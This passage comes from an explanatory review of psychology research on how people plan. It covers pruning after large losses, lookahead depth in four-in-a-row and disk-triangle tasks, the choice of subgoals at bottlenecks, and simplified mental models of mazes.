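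Faulkner and colleagues tested the second part of the theory by comparing 30 people with depression, none of them taking antidepressants, with 31 healthy people. They expected the depressed group to prune less, but both groups pruned to about the same extent. The data were almost four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. Within the depressed group, pruning was unrelated to symptom severity (a correlation of 0.07).

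The study does not rule out a link with severe depression, since most of the patients had mild or moderate symptoms. It also used only the large loss of 140, so it cannot show whether depressed people prune more or less when pruning leads to much worse results. But a 2015 study by much the same team had already failed to replicate the 2012 correlation. These studies consistently find pruning after large losses, but they offer little support for a connection with mood.

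### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

Each move in the six-box task had only one possible result. When an action can turn out in several ways, a planner can also save work by ignoring the unlikely outcomes. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, studied this in 57 people aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75. Participants steered a spaceship among six planets that added or used up fuel, in rounds of three steps. At each step they could move to the next planet, which always worked, or jump to a more distant one. In some rounds a jump reached its target 90% of the time and each of the target's two neighbours 5% of the time. In other rounds these figures were 50% and 25%.

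A planner who considers everything examines four outcomes at each step, one for moving and three for jumping, or 4³ = 64 branches over three steps. A planner who pretends that jumps always reach their target examines two outcomes per step, or 2³ = 8 branches. In simulations, this shortcut did as well as full planning when jumps were reliable and achieved 89% of the best performance when they were not, on a scale where random play scores zero.

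Models with this kind of pruning fitted people's choices better than models that considered every outcome, and Sass and colleagues found no sign that pruning differed between the two age groups. The older group did worse at the task for other reasons, including that they looked fewer steps ahead and chose less consistently.

People had not forgotten that jumps could fail. In the model that Sass and colleagues preferred, they ignored where a failed jump would take them but still marked down the value of jumping. The model multiplies that value by

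1 / (1 + κ × odds against success)

where κ measures how much a person dislikes uncertainty. The average κ was about 3 in the younger group and 16 in the older. A gain of 100 points with a 90% chance of success was therefore worth about 75 points to a typical younger participant and 36 to an older one, although its expected value is at least 90. This markdown made planning worse without saving any work. The evidence for it is less firm than the evidence for pruning, because a pruning model without it fitted about equally well after allowing for its smaller number of parameters.

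The shortcut lost people few points partly because a failed jump led to the same sorts of planet as a successful one. If a jump had carried a 5% chance of losing 1,000 points, its expected value would have been 50 points lower, and ignoring that chance could have been a serious mistake. Sass and colleagues leave open whether people weigh up such losses or drop unlikely branches automatically. They suggest checking whether people change strategy when pruning starts to lose them more points.

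### Following up the last move

In all these experiments, researchers inferred pruning from people's final choices. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, recorded more of the search. They gave 915 people positions from k-in-a-row, a larger version of noughts and crosses, and asked them to find a move that would force a win for X within three to five moves. Participants could try moves for both sides on a practice board before answering.

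Alpha-beta search needed to examine 49 positions to solve the easiest board and 97,098 to solve the hardest. People tried only 21 to 40 moves on average, and hardly more on the hard boards than on the easy ones. Their success rate fell as the boards became harder, but only by a factor of two or three.

This is partly because people concentrated on promising squares, such as those where several half-finished lines crossed. After placing an X, they also tended to look mainly at squares on lines that this X could still help complete. Amir and colleagues call this a "shutter", which is narrow if a person stays on those lines and wide if they look beyond them.

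To check that earlier moves were steering the search, researchers compared people who had played their way into a position with people who started from the same position. The first group's next moves were about 40% less varied, as measured by entropy. An alternative explanation, that people pay more attention to their own pieces than to their opponent's, predicted individual moves almost as well but would not produce this difference.

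People with a narrow shutter solved 49% of their boards, compared with 31% for a medium shutter and 21% for a wide one. But they were more likely to overlook squares where O could win at once, because those squares often were not on the lines they were following. They rarely missed an immediate win for X.

Stronger players may simply stay on the right line more often, so the success rates alone don't show that narrowing the search helps. Amir and colleagues therefore ran a search program with shutters of different widths under 1,760 combinations of boards and settings. In most combinations, a narrow shutter greatly reduced the computation without lowering the chance of finding the win. A wider shutter was sometimes worth the extra computation on easy boards when the program's estimates of the squares were unreliable.

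The shutter also helped neural networks modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns by playing against itself. With search limited to 50 simulated games per move, adding the shutter raised their win rate on the experimental boards from 27% to 55%. X had a forced win on all of these boards, so concentrating on X's own lines was likely to help. When the networks started from an empty board, the shutter helped only if they did no search.

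## How many steps ahead do people look?

Looking only a few steps ahead also shrinks a decision tree, and volunteers in the six-box task both pruned and did this. Brinkmann and colleagues estimated a stopping rate of 0.20 for ordinary moves, so a gain on the fifth move adds only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its size to the value of the first move. But the six-box task is very small, and how far a person looks ahead in it is a poor guide to how far they look in a real game.

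### Why depth is hard to measure

Researchers can't directly observe how a person searches through possible moves. In a 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain that researchers mostly infer the search by modeling it and checking how well the model predicts people's choices. This is difficult because many different searches lead to the same move.

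*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. A player starts at the bottom of a triangle of disks and repeatedly moves up to one of the two disks above. The first disk on the right is worth 64 points and the one on the left 16. The best disk the player can reach next is worth 16 points after going right and 81 after going left. A player who looks one row ahead goes right and ends with 80 points, while a player who looks two rows ahead goes left and ends with 97, so the first move shows how far ahead the player looked. If the 81 had been a 60, going left would have earned only 76, and both players would have gone right.

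Limited depth can also be hard to distinguish from other ways of limiting a search. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* compares models in which players consider only the next few rows, only values above a threshold, or only the few highest values. A player who overlooks a small reward far ahead could be doing any of these.

Another approach is to set puzzles that need a known amount of lookahead. One is the Tower of London, in which people stack disks in a certain order. According to *Approximate planning in spatial search*, people waste more moves when the best solution requires deeper planning. This suggests that people only plan to a limited depth, but longer solutions also give them more chances to forget a step.

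### Looking ahead against the clock

Snider and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by having a program repeatedly change the disks' values so that players who looked different numbers of steps ahead would take different paths. This halved the overlap but couldn't eliminate it. Six people, including two of the researchers, then played on a touchscreen while a twelve-row triangle of disks scrolled down at one of two speeds. Bigger disks earned more points.

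The researchers compared people's scores with those of simulated players that each looked a fixed number of rows ahead and took a fixed number of steps before replanning. At the slow speed, people scored about as well as simulated players that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step, or looked five rows ahead and replanned only after several steps. At the fast speed, people scored about as well as those that looked two rows ahead and replanned at every step, or looked three rows ahead and finished each plan before making another.

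This pattern would make sense if people had a fixed budget of computation. Checking every path separately takes roughly

(d + 1) × 2^d / r

additions per step. At the fast speed, the two matching strategies need 12 and about 11. A more efficient method that reuses shared sums fitted people's trade-off less well. Snider and colleagues concluded that people behaved as if they examined every path within their horizon, although nobody could consciously do that much arithmetic at about one choice per second. They suggest that the visual system may handle many disks at once.

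They also found no sign of pruning. Simulated players that pursued only large disks, or that avoided small ones, matched people's moves less well than those that used nearly all the sizes. This differs from the six-box experiments, but people in those experiments had to remember the gains and losses, while here the values were visible. Players also lost points only when they missed a disk, so there were no large losses to deter them from a path.

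The estimated depth depended on how the researchers calculated it. Counting how often people's paths overlapped with those of simulated players gave averages of 5.0 rows at the slow speed and 3.5 at the fast speed. Using only the moves that a single depth could explain gave 3.3 and 2.8. People looked further ahead at the slow speed on every measure, and this difference is better supported than any of the exact numbers. People also chose more quickly near the end of the triangle, at about the rows where the end should have come within their estimated depth.

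Looking further ahead did not always earn a higher score. A simulated player that looked five rows ahead whenever it could earned 90.0% of the maximum score on average, while one that varied its depth between one and five rows earned 93.0%. A search that stops short of the end can lead a player towards a reward with little beyond it.

### A model of four-in-a-row

Board games allow much deeper planning. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, but its rules take a minute to learn.

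Their model of a player starts with an evaluation function that counts features of the board, such as two or three pieces in a line with room to complete four. The function multiplies each count by a weight, adds a bonus for pieces near the centre, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's. The weights also depend on whose turn it is, because a player with three in a row can win immediately if they move next but can be blocked if the opponent does.

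The model then searches as follows:

1. Overlook some features at random, as an inattentive person might.
2. Follow the line of best moves for both players, as currently judged, to its last position.
3. Evaluate every legal move from there, with some random error, and prune those that score well below the best.
4. Pass the values back by minimax, which may change the line that looks best.
5. Stop with a small fixed probability, and otherwise return to step 2.

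Suppose Black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the first and finds a reply for White that lowers that move's value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the search switches to it. This is a form of best-first search, which Simon and Newell thought people could not manage because it requires remembering too many positions. The model has no memory limit, so even if it predicts people's moves well, people may be searching in a different order.

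Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person by adjusting ten numbers, including the feature weights, the pruning threshold and the stopping probability. No formula gives the probability that the model will make a particular move, so they ran it many times and compared its moves with the person's. To measure a person's planning depth, they ran the fitted model on 5,482 positions from real games and averaged the length of the best sequence of moves it found. This depth depends mostly on the stopping probability. It includes both players' moves, so a depth of five means three moves by the player and two by the opponent.

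In games between 40 people with no time limit, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that were not used to fit it. A random guess among the 36 squares of an empty board would be right about 2.8% of the time. The predictions became clearly worse when tree search, the evaluation function or random oversights were removed from the model. In one position, a player has to look through a forced sequence of ten moves to see which move avoids a loss, and the model without tree search preferred the losing move.

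Choices alone can't confirm that people go through these steps, so the researchers also compared the model's search with people's thinking times and eye movements. They gave the model a rule for stopping once its decision was unlikely to change, and the size of its search tree then predicted how long people would think with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment, they tracked the eyes of ten players. The squares in the model's search matched where people looked, with an average correlation of 0.54, and squares up to seven moves deep in its best line contributed to the match. When people missed a chance to complete four in a row, they usually hadn't looked at the winning square.

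These checks make it likely that people were searching ahead, though a player may look at an important square without imagining a move there. The search model is also incomplete. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on 10.9 million games from a mobile app to see how predictable people's moves are. Their best network predicted moves considerably better than the search model did. Giving the search model a new weighting for defensive play closed only about a tenth of the gap.

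### Practice and time pressure

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people planned about four to six moves ahead. They note that this is more than players report or earlier studies found, and give two reasons. Random errors add up along each line, so the model plans its later moves only loosely. The model also stops at random and often keeps planning after its decision has settled. A more sensible stopping rule gave lower estimates, but choices alone are not enough to determine how strict that rule should be.

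Differences between people or sessions are more reliable, because they hold under many versions of the model. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They also played faster by the end, so the extra depth did not come from longer thought. Among 1,000 users of the mobile app, depth rose by a little under one move over 100 games.

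In the laboratory, players gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, between their first and last sessions. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' feature weights did not improve, perhaps because they were already sensible. App users began with worse weights and improved them.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, relates it to an old debate about whether experts mainly recognize patterns or look further ahead. De Groot had chess players think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones were better at rebuilding positions from memory. Kuperwajs and colleagues review later chess studies, whose findings conflict on whether experts search more deeply. In four-in-a-row, experienced players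 were also better at rebuilding useful patterns. In one test position, they restored a line of three 84% of the time, compared with 42% for novices. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognize patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, which would let them search deeper.

Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated depth was about 0.6 of a move greater with the longest limit than with the shortest, but they did not play better. According to the fitted model, people also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. The researchers call this a potential explanation, and it is unclear why more time would make people less attentive.

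### Planning a few steps and remembering the rest

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people plan a few steps and then use the stored values of model-free choice in place of an evaluation function. They call this "plan-until-habit". With one step of planning, the value of an action is

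Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q_habit(s′, a′) ]

Bellman's equation can use a stored value in place of the calculated value of the next state. The choice is then pure habit if there are no steps of planning, and full planning if there are enough steps to reach the end.

The disk example shows how much can depend on the stored value. Suppose the player looks only one row ahead and adds a remembered estimate of what usually follows:

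| First move | Points at once | Best points afterwards | Fairly accurate memory | Outdated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 16 | 81 | 75 | 10 |
| Right | 64 | 16 | 20 | 30 |

With the fairly accurate memory, left looks worth 91 and right 84, so the player goes left and earns 97, just as if they had looked two rows ahead. With the outdated memory, left looks worth 26 and right 94, so the player goes right and earns 80. That loses 17 points, but if the 81-point disk were worth 500, the player would still go right and would lose 436.

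More generally, suppose no stored value is wrong by more than e. A planner that simulates k steps correctly then misjudges each option by at most γ^k × e. The option it picks can be worse than the best one by at most

2 × γ^k × e

provided that it chooses well afterwards. With γ at 0.9 and errors of up to 10 points, the greatest possible loss is 18 points after one step of lookahead and about 12 after five. With errors of up to 1 point, it is 1.8 after a single step. Better stored values can therefore be worth more than several extra steps of search.

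To see whether people plan this way, Keramati and colleagues gave 30 students a task with two choices in a row. Each choice usually led to one state but led to another 30% of the time. A reward lay in one of four final states and moved after about five rounds. What people did after finding it depended on how they planned, because a final state that was a rare result of one first choice could be easier to reach from the other:

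| How the player reached the reward | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat first choice | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half of the students had 2 seconds for each choice and the others had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning with stored values best explained the first choice, without including pure habit. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning. Stored values seem to have mattered, because the only reward came at the end, and a planner who counted everything after the first step as zero would have had no preference between the first choices.

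Each group had only 15 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The hurried students also completed 500 rounds instead of 350, and the extra practice may have strengthened their habits. The task allowed at most two steps of planning, so it can show that people mix planning with memory but not how far they would plan in a longer problem.

### Playing a game for the first time

A new player has no stored values for a game and little sense of which positions are good. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 121 board games, most of them unfamiliar variants of noughts and crosses. The boards and rules varied, and in some games the first player to complete a line lost. More than 1,000 people took part across four experiments.

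The Intuitive Gamer model looks just one move ahead. It scores each move by the line it would extend, the opposing line it would block and its distance from the centre. The scores for lines double with each extra piece. In a game of four in a row, completing a line earns 32 points, blocking an opponent's winning move earns 16, making three in a row earns 8, and stopping the opponent from making three earns about 5.7. Playing near the centre adds a point or two. The model usually picks a high-scoring move but sometimes picks a lower-scoring one.

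For comparison, Collins and colleagues built an Expert Gamer that searches about five moves deep, following van Opheusden and colleagues, and a Random Gamer that picks any legal move. They then had 302 people play one another at noughts and crosses and 40 of the new games, with nobody playing the same game twice. Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer assigned people's actual moves about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, on a geometric average. It had the largest weight in the best mixture of the three models for 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a line loses.

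Shallow simulation also explained how people judged games before playing them. A group of 238 people estimated how likely each side was to win. The Intuitive Gamer accounted for 81% of the variation in their average estimates, compared with 65% for the Expert Gamer and 47% for the Random Gamer. The Intuitive Gamer played about six imaginary games against itself for each simulated person. The Expert Gamer evaluated about 500 times as many boards as the Intuitive Gamer did.

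These results seem hard to reconcile with estimates of four to six moves. Practice doesn't seem to explain the difference, because van Opheusden's players already had an estimated depth of about five in their first session. Part of the gap probably comes from the models. The Intuitive Gamer gives a high score to blocking a line that would win on the opponent's next turn, a threat that a simpler evaluation function would find only by searching another ply. The Expert Gamer searched by the same amount for everyone, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted each player separately. Collins and colleagues also have yet to test how well the Expert Gamer matches experienced players. Its poor fit is therefore good evidence against that kind of deep search in beginners, but it doesn't show that they never look beyond one move. Late in a game, when fewer legal moves remained, deeper versions of the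 model predicted people's choices about as well as the one-step version.

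## How do people split and simplify long tasks?

A person who looks only about five steps ahead can still plan a ten-step route by first choosing a midpoint to pass through. If there are two options at each step and the person already knows a good midpoint, they examine 32 sequences for each half, or 64 in all, instead of 1,024. The midpoint is a subgoal, like those in means-ends analysis.

Splitting the task saves no work if the planner has to find the midpoint by trial, because testing sixteen candidates at 64 sequences each means examining 1,024 sequences again. A subgoal can also lie off the best route. If it is six steps from the start and six from the goal, the planner examines 128 sequences and ends up with a twelve-step route instead of a ten-step one. That is worthwhile only if taking two extra steps is less of a burden than examining another 896 sequences.

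Some subgoals slow the planner down. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated programs that learned by trial and error to get from one room of a building to another. A program with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest route much faster than one with no routines. A program with routines for reaching the corners of the rooms learned much more slowly than either.

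### Reusing parts of earlier plans

In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) used the six-box task to see how people split up a sequence of moves when nobody tells them to. Volunteers planned three to five moves, and the large loss was always 70. They tended to break the sequence into fragments that ended with the move from box 1 to box 2, which gained 140.

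Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, a commentary on the experiment, discuss a five-move problem that starts from box 5:

| Route | Gains and losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best | −70, +140, −70, −70, +140 | 70 |
| Most often chosen | −20, −20, +140, −20, −20 | 60 |

A planner who finds the best three moves and then the best two from there will take the second route, because after three moves it is worth 100 points and the best route is worth 0. This planner examines 8 + 4 = 12 sequences instead of 32, but ends up with 10 fewer points than the best route would give. Pruning would lead to the same choice, because the best route begins with a large loss, so we can't tell from this problem alone which shortcut people were using.

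Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models to people's choices across the whole task. They concluded that people's subgoals reduced the computation almost as much as the best possible subgoals would have. But within a fragment, people still pruned after large losses even when this made their plans worse. Daniel and colleagues add that the gain of 140 was an obvious place to end a fragment, and that people might not split a task so well without such a cue.

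People also stored fragments and reused them. Each volunteer came to favour particular sequences, depending partly on what they had happened to do early in the task. A sequence stored and chosen as one unit is called a chunk. Reusing a chunk saves the planner from repeating a search, but it also repeats any mistake in the original solution.

A chunk can also fail when something changes along the way. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, note that researchers often define chunks as sequences that run without regard to the states in between. Their example of a path worth storing is the one from your bed to your bedroom door. If you follow it as a chunk in the dark, you will walk into a chair that wasn't there yesterday. A routine that aims for the door but checks each position on the way would go around the chair.

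Larger units also put less strain on memory. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) describes simulated planners that tended to lose their place in a long sequence. Those that jumped from one subgoal to the next could still reach the goal in cases where those that imagined every step failed completely.

### Bottlenecks

Doorways make good subgoals because many routes pass through them. Solway and colleagues generalized this idea by measuring how easily an agent with a given set of routines could find the best route for every trip it might have to make. Their measure is the probability that the agent would get every choice right if it set each one at random. A routine used on many trips raises this probability because the agent has to get it right only once.

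Suppose ten different trips begin with the same three moves out of a room, and the agent has three options at each location. Without a routine, the probability of choosing all 30 moves correctly at random is (1/3)^30. With a routine for leaving the room, the agent must get the three moves right once and then choose the routine from four options on each trip. The probability of doing so is (1/3)^3 × (1/4)^10, about seven million times higher. A routine for reaching a corner also adds an option, but few trips use it.

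Solway and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether people find the subgoals that this measure favours. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a small town one location at a time, without seeing a map. Each of the ten locations had exactly three neighbours, but the town had two halves joined by a single link. People then chose a site for a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere during later deliveries. Allowing for chance, they chose the two locations at the link 4.4 times as often as the others.

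The next two experiments did not mention bus stops and used a town whose halves met at a single location, the bottleneck. When ten people had to name the locations along a route in any order, they tended to start with the one in the middle. Another 21 people judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route between two others, and they gave correct answers faster when it was the bottleneck.

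The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, whose positions fall into three regions depending on which peg holds the largest disk. Some problems have two shortest solutions, one that crosses between regions once, by moving the largest disk a single time, and one that crosses twice. Of 35 people, 17 usually took the solution with one crossing and seven usually took the other. Minimizing the number of moves would not favor either solution.

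The bus-stop result is the least convincing of the four as evidence about planning. Correa and colleagues (2020) calculated how much work subgoals would save in a breadth-first search of each town. The central location was the best subgoal in the second town, but no subgoal saved any work in the first. A bus stop that people can reach from anywhere also serves a different purpose from a subgoal, since its best site is the one closest to everything else.

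### Choosing subgoals that make search cheaper

Solway and colleagues' measure does not include the time a planner spends searching. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, made that time part of the definition of a good subgoal. Their theory has three levels, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Action-level planning finds a route to one subgoal, such as the streets that lead to a café.
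2. Subtask-level planning chooses which subgoals to use on a particular trip, such as going to the café and then to the post office.
3. Task decomposition chooses a set of subgoals to keep for all the trips a person might make in that area.

At the first level, the reward for planning from state s to subgoal z is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × [ −length(π) − t ]

Here π is the route that the search finds and t is the time the search takes. The formula averages over both because some search methods involve chance. At the second level, the value of being at s when the final goal is g and the available subgoals are the set Z is

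V(s, g, Z) = max over z of [ R(s, z) + V(z, g, Z) ]

The planner may choose any subgoal in Z or go straight for g, where the value is zero. This is Bellman's equation with whole routes in place of single actions. At the third level, the value of a set of subgoals is its average over possible trips, weighted by how often each trip comes up:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) × V(s, g, Z)

Suppose a planner subtracts one point for each step in a route and one for each unit of search needed to find it. The direct route from work to the post office has 10 steps and takes 40 units of search, so its value is −50. Going by the café splits the trip into two legs of 6 steps each, which take 12 and 14 units to plan. The legs are worth −18 and −20, for a total of −38, so the planner goes by the café even though that route is two steps longer. If the direct route took only 10 units to find, it would be worth −20 and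 the planner would take it instead.

The best subgoals also depend on how the planner searches. Breadth-first search visits every state that is closer to the start than the goal is. On an open grid, 221 squares are within ten steps of the start but only 61 are within five, so two five-step searches visit 122 squares. On the example grid in the 2020 paper, one well-placed subgoal roughly halved the number of squares visited, to 26 for breadth-first search and 13 for A*.

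Iterative-deepening search explores one step ahead, then starts again and explores two steps ahead, and so on until it finds the goal. It keeps only its current route in memory, much as de Groot's chess players did, so it visits the same squares repeatedly. The repetition grows quickly with distance, so two short searches take much less computation than a long one.

Setting a midpoint as a subgoal does not help a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour until it reaches the goal. The walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint, and requiring the midpoint first rules out those successes. If every route passes through the midpoint anyway, the subgoal makes no difference.

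Correa and colleagues compared their theory with others on all 11,117 different ways to connect eight locations into a single network. Earlier studies had mostly used a few hand-picked networks with obvious bottlenecks, where nearly every theory predicts the same subgoals. Across the full set, the predictions often differed. Those of the search-cost theory with iterative deepening were much the same as those of a simple measure called betweenness centrality, which is how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations. In a row of five houses, for example, the middle house lies between four of the ten possible pairs, its neighbours each lie between three, and the end houses lie between none.

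Correa and colleagues then tested people on 30 of these networks. They analysed data from 806 people, after excluding 146 others who took too many unnecessary steps. The locations appeared as icons at random places around a circle, so people could not use distance on the screen to plan a route. Each person made 30 trips between locations that were not directly connected. People could study the whole network between trips, but during a trip they saw only the connections from their current location. The researchers also added short trips to other locations so that the most central location would not be by far the most visited.

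Afterwards, people saw ten pairs of locations and said which location, if any, they would set as a subgoal for the trip between each pair. The table compares how well different measures predicted their answers, using likelihood-ratio statistics, which measure the improvement over random choice.

| Predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 |
| Search cost with iterative deepening | 5,183 |
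| Search cost with breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| Measure from Solway and colleagues | 3,930 |
| How often people had visited each location | 3,223 |
| Search cost with a random walk | 687 |

The pattern supports the idea that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for search. However, betweenness centrality predicted the answers best, and it doesn't take that computation into account. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use it to approximate the full calculation. People may instead favour central places for some other reason, and the two measures agree too closely for this experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Betweenness isn't easy to calculate either, because it requires the shortest paths between all pairs of locations. A person could estimate it by counting visits to each location, but visit counts predicted the answers much less well.

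The experiment also relied on people's own reports of their subgoals, and the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help. The reports did have some connection with behaviour. The more often people named subgoals, the shorter their routes tended to be (a correlation of −0.29). When a trip had several shortest routes, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75% of the time, compared with the 71% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. This difference is small, but reliable in so large a sample.

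### Where people look before they move

Eye movements provide evidence that does not depend on asking people about subgoals. Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) recorded the gaze of 34 people in virtual reality for *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*. Before each trip, participants had 15 seconds to study a map from above. The map then disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals. The map showed three or six places where the goals might be, so a good plan had to allow for some of those places being empty.

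People's eyes first made large jumps across the map. The jumps then became shorter, people looked at each place for longer, and their gaze moved closer to the route they would later take. Gordon and colleagues interpret this as top-down planning, in which people settle the main stages of a route before filling in the details. We would expect this pattern if people planned through subgoals. But people might also look widely at first and narrowly later if they compared whole routes and then checked the best one.

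Gordon and colleagues compared ten ways of predicting where people would look, scoring each by its distance from the actual pattern of gaze, so lower scores are better. The best predictor, with a score of 16.5, was how much blocking or opening a square would change distances to the goals across the whole map. This measure picks out narrow openings and possible shortcuts, which resemble the bottlenecks in the earlier experiments. Predicting that people would look at the goals and the squares next to them scored 25.8.

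The best measure was only slightly ahead of other predictors, however. A predictor that favored squares on shortest paths from which more goals were visible scored 17.5. A version of the best measure that considered only distances from the starting point scored 23.8, worse than most of the alternatives. People seem to look for places that matter to the layout of the map, but it is less clear what makes a place matter to them.

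The most successful third of participants looked earlier at places from which they could work out where both goals were. The least successful third at first spent more time on the first fork in the route. These are correlations, so good planners may choose better subgoals, or people who understand the map quickly may do both well.

### Leaving things out of the problem

A planner can also make search cheaper by simplifying its model of the situation. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed a precise account for one kind of simplification, in which the planner ignores some of the objects in front of it. They call the resulting simplified model a construal, and they define its value as

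value = utility of the resulting plan in the real world − number of objects in the construal

The planner works out the best plan as if the ignored objects did not exist. The first term measures how well that plan would work with all the objects present. In the maze experiments, the objects were obstacles and each step reduced the score by one point.

Suppose obstacle A blocks the straight route to the goal. The left detour looks 12 steps long, but obstacle B blocks it further on. The right detour takes 14 steps. Obstacle C is in a corner that no sensible route goes near.

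| Obstacles in the construal | Result in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes straight ahead and gets stuck at A | Very low |
| A | Goes left and gets stuck at B | Very low |
| A and B | Goes right and arrives in 14 steps | −14 − 2 = −16 |
| A, B and C | Goes right and arrives in 14 steps | −14 − 3 = −17 |

The best construal includes A and B. B is far from the final route, but the planner would take the wrong turn if the construal left it out.

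In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory included. Another 78 people solved mazes with obstacles like B and then said which of two obstacles had been present. They also better remembered the obstacles that mattered to the plan, including those far from the best route.

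People might have remembered these obstacles only because of their position on the screen or because they steered around them. To check, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to people doing an unrelated task and had others follow a trail of markers through the mazes without planning. The theory still helped explain the planners' memories after accounting for both groups' results. In another version, people saw an obstacle only when they moved the mouse over it, and they were more likely to uncover the ones the theory included.

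Selective memory could also be a side effect of ordinary search. Someone who began with the whole maze in mind might remember mainly the obstacles that their imagined routes ran into. Ho and colleagues tested ten other predictors, including several based on search and on distance. Their theory improved the fit on all nine measures they collected, and removing it always worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

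### Attention and building the model during planning

People's construals differ from the ideal ones in a consistent way. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of these data sets and ran a new eye-tracking experiment. They found that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too, even when the neighbours made no difference to the route. The researchers compare attention to a spotlight that lights up everything within a certain distance. Averaging the theory's predictions over nearby obstacles improved the fit in all three data sets.

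Ho and colleagues' original theory did best when the obstacles that mattered were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. People also solved these mazes faster and took more direct routes. This suggests that how well people simplify a problem depends partly on whether its layout suits their eyesight and attention.

People were quicker on maze trials where their awareness differed more from the ideal construal, so poor simplification did not necessarily make them perform worse. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect that the layout of the mazes partly explains this. The mazes were also easy. People solved 95% of them within 20 seconds and took close to the shortest route, so the mazes are a weak test of how much an imperfect construal harms performance.

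The theory has a larger problem as a description of what people do in their heads. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and the model makes a plan for each one and then tests each plan in the full maze. This takes far more computation than planning once with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by presenting their theory as a standard of good simplification and leaving open how people reach it.

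*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that needs less computation. Its model starts with only the goal, the moving dot and the walls that every maze shares. It plans a route and follows it in simulation, checking the next square against the real maze. If an obstacle is in the way, the model adds it and plans again from there. It gradually forgets obstacles it has not needed for a while. The model never has to compare construals, because it builds one from the obstacles its simulated route runs into.

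The two models predicted the memory test results in Ho and colleagues' data about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the new model and 0.93 for the old one. The new model was better at predicting which hidden obstacles people would uncover, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 on two sets of mazes, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the old model.

To separate the theories further, Chen and colleagues asked people to predict which of five buckets a falling ball would land in after bouncing off various objects. Some objects lay in the ball's path but did not affect which bucket it landed in. Others would change the result greatly, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Ho and colleagues' theory predicted that people would remember the second kind better, but they remembered the first kind better, as the new model predicted. The new model's predictions had a correlation of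 0.84 with people's memory, while the older theory's had a correlation of −0.65. The mouse movements are more direct evidence about planning, though, because predicting where a ball will land does not involve choosing between plans.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 40 random mazes, measuring route length, nodes expanded and obstacles stored. Building the model during planning gave the best balance under most assumptions about how heavily to penalize each of these. Including every obstacle from the start was better when the penalty for search was high and the penalty for storage was low. Choosing the ideal construal in advance was better only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for storage.

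The new model found good routes in these mazes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest. When its imagined route meets an obstacle, it replans from that point rather than from the start. A person who plans this way may therefore head towards a dead end and then add a detour, when a different first turn would have led to a shorter route.

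## What makes a planning shortcut rational when thinking has a cost?

A shortcut that sometimes leads to a worse plan can still be worth taking if it saves enough thinking. Correa and colleagues' theory of subgoals and the theory of construals both include this trade-off by subtracting a cost from the value of the resulting plan. Resource-rational analysis extends the calculation to each step of planning, including what to think about next and when to stop.

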